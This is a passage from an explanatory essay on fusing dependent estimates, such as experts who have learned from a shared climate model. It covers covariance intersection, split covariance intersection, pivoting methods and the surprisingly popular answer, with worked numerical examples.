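*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists some common causes of this problem. Sources may reuse the same map or the same starting belief, or one may already contain the other's measurements. An expert who has learned from a model fits either description. It first suggests exchanging only new information where possible, instead of complete estimates. Organisers of an expert survey could try this by asking what an expert's evidence suggests apart from the model, but she would have to know which part of her opinion came from that evidence. Where exchanging only new information isn't enough, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends cautious methods such as covariance intersection.

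### Covariance intersection

Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced covariance intersection in 1997 for combining estimates whose dependence is unknown. For a single quantity with estimates *x*₁ and *x*₂ and variances *V*₁ and *V*₂, the combined variance *V* and estimate *x* are

1/*V* = *w*/*V*₁ + (1 − *w*)/*V*₂

*x* = *V* × (*w* *x*₁/*V*₁ + (1 − *w*) *x*₂/*V*₂),

where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. The usual rule for independent sources adds the two precisions. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of them, so the result can never be more precise than the better source.

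The stated variance *V* is never smaller than the true variance, whatever the correlation between the errors. The true variance is largest when the errors are perfectly correlated, and the standard deviation of the combined estimate is then *V* × (*w*/√*V*₁ + (1 − *w*)/√*V*₂). The square of a weighted average is never larger than the weighted average of the squares, so the true variance is at most *V*² × (*w*/*V*₁ + (1 − *w*)/*V*₂), which equals *V*.

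The assessor chooses *w* to minimize *V*, which for a single quantity means giving all the weight to the more precise source. The expert who averaged a model's 3 K into her own judgment had an estimate of 3.5 K with a standard deviation of 0.71 K, compared with 1 K for the model. Covariance intersection therefore leaves her estimate and its range unchanged, however many times the assessor adds the model again. This is correct here because her estimate already includes the model.

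But the method would have given her no benefit from the model in the first place, leaving her standard deviation at 1 K even though the model's independent evidence justified reducing it to 0.71 K. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) works through the same case, two estimates with a variance of 1. It attributes the lost precision to not knowing the correlation, and gives this as a reason to measure the correlation instead of only guarding against it.

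Covariance intersection overstates the uncertainty by more as the number of sources grows. If twenty models each have a standard deviation of 1 K and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their average has a standard deviation of 0.72 K. An assessor who assumes independence would state 0.22 K, and one who uses covariance intersection would state 1 K. The covariance intersection figure is much closer, and it overstates the uncertainty instead of understating it.

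### Why two quantities are different

Covariance intersection is more useful when sources are accurate about different quantities. To combine estimates of several quantities, the assessor applies the same formula to covariance matrices, which record the variance for each quantity and how the errors are related.

Suppose two studies estimate how much Greenland and Antarctica will add to sea level. In arbitrary units, the first study's variances are 1 for Greenland and 4 for Antarctica, and the second study's are 4 and 1. Within each study, the two errors are unrelated. The best weight, *w* = 0.5, gives a variance of 1.6 for each ice sheet, whereas assuming the studies are independent would give 0.8. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) shows a similar case, in which two sources are precise in perpendicular directions and covariance intersection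 again gives twice the variance obtained by assuming independence.

For Greenland alone, the first study is better than the combination, because its variance is 1 rather than 1.6. The combination helps a coastal planner who needs the total from both ice sheets. Either study alone gives a variance of 5 for that total. Using the more precise study for each ice sheet could give a variance as high as 4, because the two errors may be perfectly correlated. Covariance intersection guarantees a variance of at most 3.2.

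If the sources are right on average, no other weighted sum of the two estimates can guarantee a tighter bound on the overall error without further information. Reinhardt and colleagues proved this in 2015 for sources that both estimate every quantity. *Conservative fusion of unbiased partial state estimates* (Trumpf, Zamani and Manzie, 2025) extended the proof to sources that each cover only some of the quantities. An assessor who wants a narrower range therefore has to learn more about how the sources depend on each other.

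### The guarantee requires honest inputs

Forsling and colleagues require that neither source already understate its own error. The method can't add caution that the sources lack, so Trumpf and colleagues prefer to say that it preserves caution.

For a single quantity, the method gives all the weight to the source with the smallest stated error, so when this condition is broken, an overconfident source overrides an honest one. In the earlier example of modellers who became stricter as their results converged, the surviving models settled near 3.64 K with a spread of about 0.16 K, although the correct value was 3 K. If an assessor treated that spread as the models' error and combined the result with an outsider's honest estimate of 3 ± 1 K, covariance intersection would discard the outsider's estimate.

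An assessor would therefore have to widen overconfident ranges first. Questions with known answers, like those used in Cooke's performance weighting, could help her judge how much to widen them, but not how much to allow for errors that appear only in a much warmer world.

### When part of the dependence is known

A less conservative version, split covariance intersection, divides each source's error into a part that is independent of the other sources and a part that may not be. Suppose two sources each have an error variance of 1, and the assessor knows that half of it is independent. Averaging the two estimates with equal weights reduces the independent part to 0.25, but the other part is kept at 0.5 because those errors may be perfectly correlated. The combined variance is 0.75, compared with 1 for ordinary covariance intersection and 0.5 under full independence.

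Cros, Amblard and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection*, extended this method to also use known correlated errors. They proved that the new version gives the best guaranteed bound for two sources and tested it in simulations of sensor networks. They also warn that calculating with a merely plausible correlation can understate the error too. This warning applies to the formula for the effective number of sources, because its accuracy depends on the assumed correlation.

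Engineers often know part of the dependence between estimates because they built the sensors, but *Harmonic Mean Density Fusion in Distributed Tracking* (2024) argues that nobody can identify the independent part of an estimate in a tracking network. This seems even harder for an expert's judgment. An expert might guess that half of her uncertainty about clouds is unrelated to the models she has used, but she has no design document to check this against.

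The applications Forsling and colleagues list include tracking objects, locating robots and a medical use, but not panels of scientists who share a model. The case for using the method for such panels therefore rests on the mathematics.

### Asking experts to predict each other

Covariance intersection keeps the uncertainty range from being too narrow, but it doesn't correct an estimate that a shared model has pulled in the wrong direction. In 2019, Palley and Soll proposed a correction called pivoting in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*. Each judge gives an estimate and also predicts the average estimate of the other judges. Judges who know what everyone has seen will expect the others' estimates to stay close to what that information suggests, so their predictions help reveal the shared information.

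Suppose the true value is 5 and every judge has seen a model's estimate of 3. Each judge also has private evidence, which averages 5 across a large group. They all give the model and their own evidence equal weight, so their average estimate is 4.

To predict the others' average, a judge assumes that they too give half the weight to the model's 3. She doesn't know their private evidence, but her best guess of its average is her own estimate of the true value. The average prediction is therefore half of 3 plus half of 4, or 3.5. The average estimate, 4, is 0.5 higher than the average prediction, so the assessor raises the estimate by 0.5, to 4.5. This adjustment, called the "minimal pivot", removes half of the error, and the assessor doesn't need to know what the model said.

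If she also knows the weight *w* that the judges gave their private evidence, she can recover the true value from

average estimate + (average estimate − average prediction) / *w*.

Here *w* is 0.5, so the result is 4 + 0.5/0.5 = 5.

The minimal pivot removes a share *w* of the error, so it helps least when the judges rely most on the model. If *w*, the weight on private evidence, were only 0.2, the average estimate would be 3.4 and the average prediction 3.08. The minimal pivot would give 3.72, which is closer to the model than to the truth. An assessor who knew *w* would again get the true value of 5, but one who mistakenly used 0.1 would get 6.6.

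In *Neutral Pivoting*, Rilling (2024) suggests moving by twice the difference instead. This "neutral pivot" gives exactly 5 in the first example and 4.04 in the second. Rilling proves that twice the difference is the largest fixed correction that, in a large group, is never expected to do worse than the plain average. The proof covers groups in which some or all judges have private evidence, but assumes each judge's private evidence is separate from everyone else's.

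That assumption matters because the neutral pivot in the first example removes the model's influence entirely, which is right for a large group whose private errors cancel. But if the model is as accurate as each judge's private evidence, it should get a quarter of the weight in a group of three judges, and the minimal pivot gives it that. If the private errors also have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the judges read the same papers on past climates, the model should get at least a third of the weight regardless of the number of judges, and both pivots would correct too much.

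### How well did pivoting work?

Palley and Soll tested pivoting with biased coins because this let them control who knew what. Participants saw a shared sample of a coin's flips and estimated how often it would land heads. In one version, everyone also saw a private sample. In another, only some did, and in a third, some participants saw an extra sample that was the same for each of them. Palley and Soll also asked people to estimate the prices of groceries from pictures. Palley and Satopää later asked people to estimate the calories in pictured food.

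Rilling recalculated the results of all these experiments. The table gives each method's typical error (root mean squared error) and, in brackets, its reduction relative to the simple average.

| Task | Simple average | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, everyone has a private sample | 7.5 | 5.3 (29%) | 5.3 (30%) |
| Coins, some have a private sample | 12.8 | 10.7 (16%) | 9.4 (27%) |
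| Coins, some share one extra sample | 9.3 | 8.5 (8%) | 8.5 (8%) |
| Grocery prices | 8.9 | 8.3 (7%) | 7.8 (13%) |
| Calories | 419 | 399 (5%) | 382 (9%) |

Pivoting helped in every task. The neutral pivot reduced the error by more than a quarter in the first two versions of the coin task, but by only 8 to 13% in the other three tasks. The third version of the coin task is probably the most like climate science, since better-informed experts often get their extra knowledge from the same published evidence. The gain in that version was small and not statistically significant.

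The participants' estimates and their predictions of others' estimates both drifted towards 50% heads. Palley and Soll suspect that some participants also assumed coins are fair, although nobody had told them so. The minimal pivot worked best for coins that were nearly fair and worse for strongly biased ones. It may therefore work poorly in a field that has regarded 3 K as normal since 1979 if the true value is far from 3 K.

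Rilling also calculated in hindsight the best multiple of the difference for each of twelve datasets. The best multiple was above two in nine datasets and above five in half of the twelve. This suggests that even the neutral pivot usually adjusts too little. But an assessor with a single question about the future can't calculate the best multiple in advance, and it evidently varies a lot.

### The surprisingly popular answer

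A related method works for questions with a fixed set of answers. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people to vote and to predict how others would vote, then chose the answer that got more votes than predicted.

When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly say "yes" and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say "no" and expect to be in the minority. The average predicted share of "yes" votes is therefore very high. The actual share is lower, so "no" wins even though most people voted "yes".

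Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and artwork prices. Overall, it made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. Errors fell by 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted nearly even votes, so their predictions gave the method little useful information.

Art professionals know that few works sell for more than $30,000, and each reasonably allows for this when judging an unfamiliar piece, so a majority vote counts this shared knowledge once per person. In the art experiment, the average professional had a 30% chance of putting a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular method corrected for this by accepting the higher category when about a quarter of the votes supported it.

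These professionals and the dermatologists who judged the skin lesions are closer to a scientific panel than people guessing coin flips are. But neither they nor the judges in Rilling's twelve datasets had learned from a common scientific model.

An organiser could use the method to ask climate scientists whether climate sensitivity is above 4 K. If 30% said yes and the panel had predicted 20%, the method would select "yes". That would be reasonable if the 30% had each found separate evidence. But if they had all worked on the same hot model, and their colleagues had underestimated how many of them were on the panel, the method would select an answer based on one model's error.

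### Newer uses of people's predictions

Some forecasters push an averaged probability further from 50% because they think averaging makes a group's forecast too cautious. *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs*, a 2024 working paper, points out that this can make the forecast worse if everyone started from the same biased belief. Its method estimates that belief from people's predictions of the average forecast, then moves the forecast away from it. The paper's experiments suggest that this improves calibration, and the method comes closer to addressing the feedback-loop problem than most work on group forecasts.

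The 2025 preprint *Meta-Predictions Enhance Social Learning* proposes the simpler method of showing group members who among them is good at predicting the others' judgments. In two preregistered experiments, this consistently helped individual decision-makers. It might work less well among climate scientists, because an expert can probably predict her colleagues' average estimate of climate sensitivity just by remembering the IPCC's best estimate. Her accuracy would then be little evidence of what she knows herself.

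### Experts with nothing to add, or no idea what they share

None of these methods can correct a shared model if the experts have no other evidence. If the model's estimate is 3 and every expert repeats it, they will also predict that the others will answer 3. The difference between their answers and their predictions is zero, so every form of pivoting leaves the answer at 3. In a vote, the winning answer is as popular as people expected. Covariance intersection also returns 3, though it stops the assessor from stating a narrower range than the model's own. Prelec and colleagues accept this limit and suggest wording a question about global warming to ask what is more likely given current evidence, which can be answered correctly even if the evidence is misleading.

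Pivoting also fails if the experts have private evidence but don't recognise the model's influence. In the first example, suppose each judge believes that she and the others all reached their estimates independently. She then predicts that the others' average will equal her own estimate. The average prediction is therefore 4, the same as the average estimate, so pivoting leaves the average estimate unchanged even though the model still accounts for half of every judgment.

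If judges are wrong about what their colleagues think, the correction can move the estimate in the wrong direction. If publicity about hot models led the judges to expect their colleagues' estimates to average 4.5, the minimal pivot would lower their estimate from 4 to 3.5, further from the true value of 5. The assessor would see only the two averages, so they couldn't distinguish this case from one where the judges were right about each other and the model had been too high.
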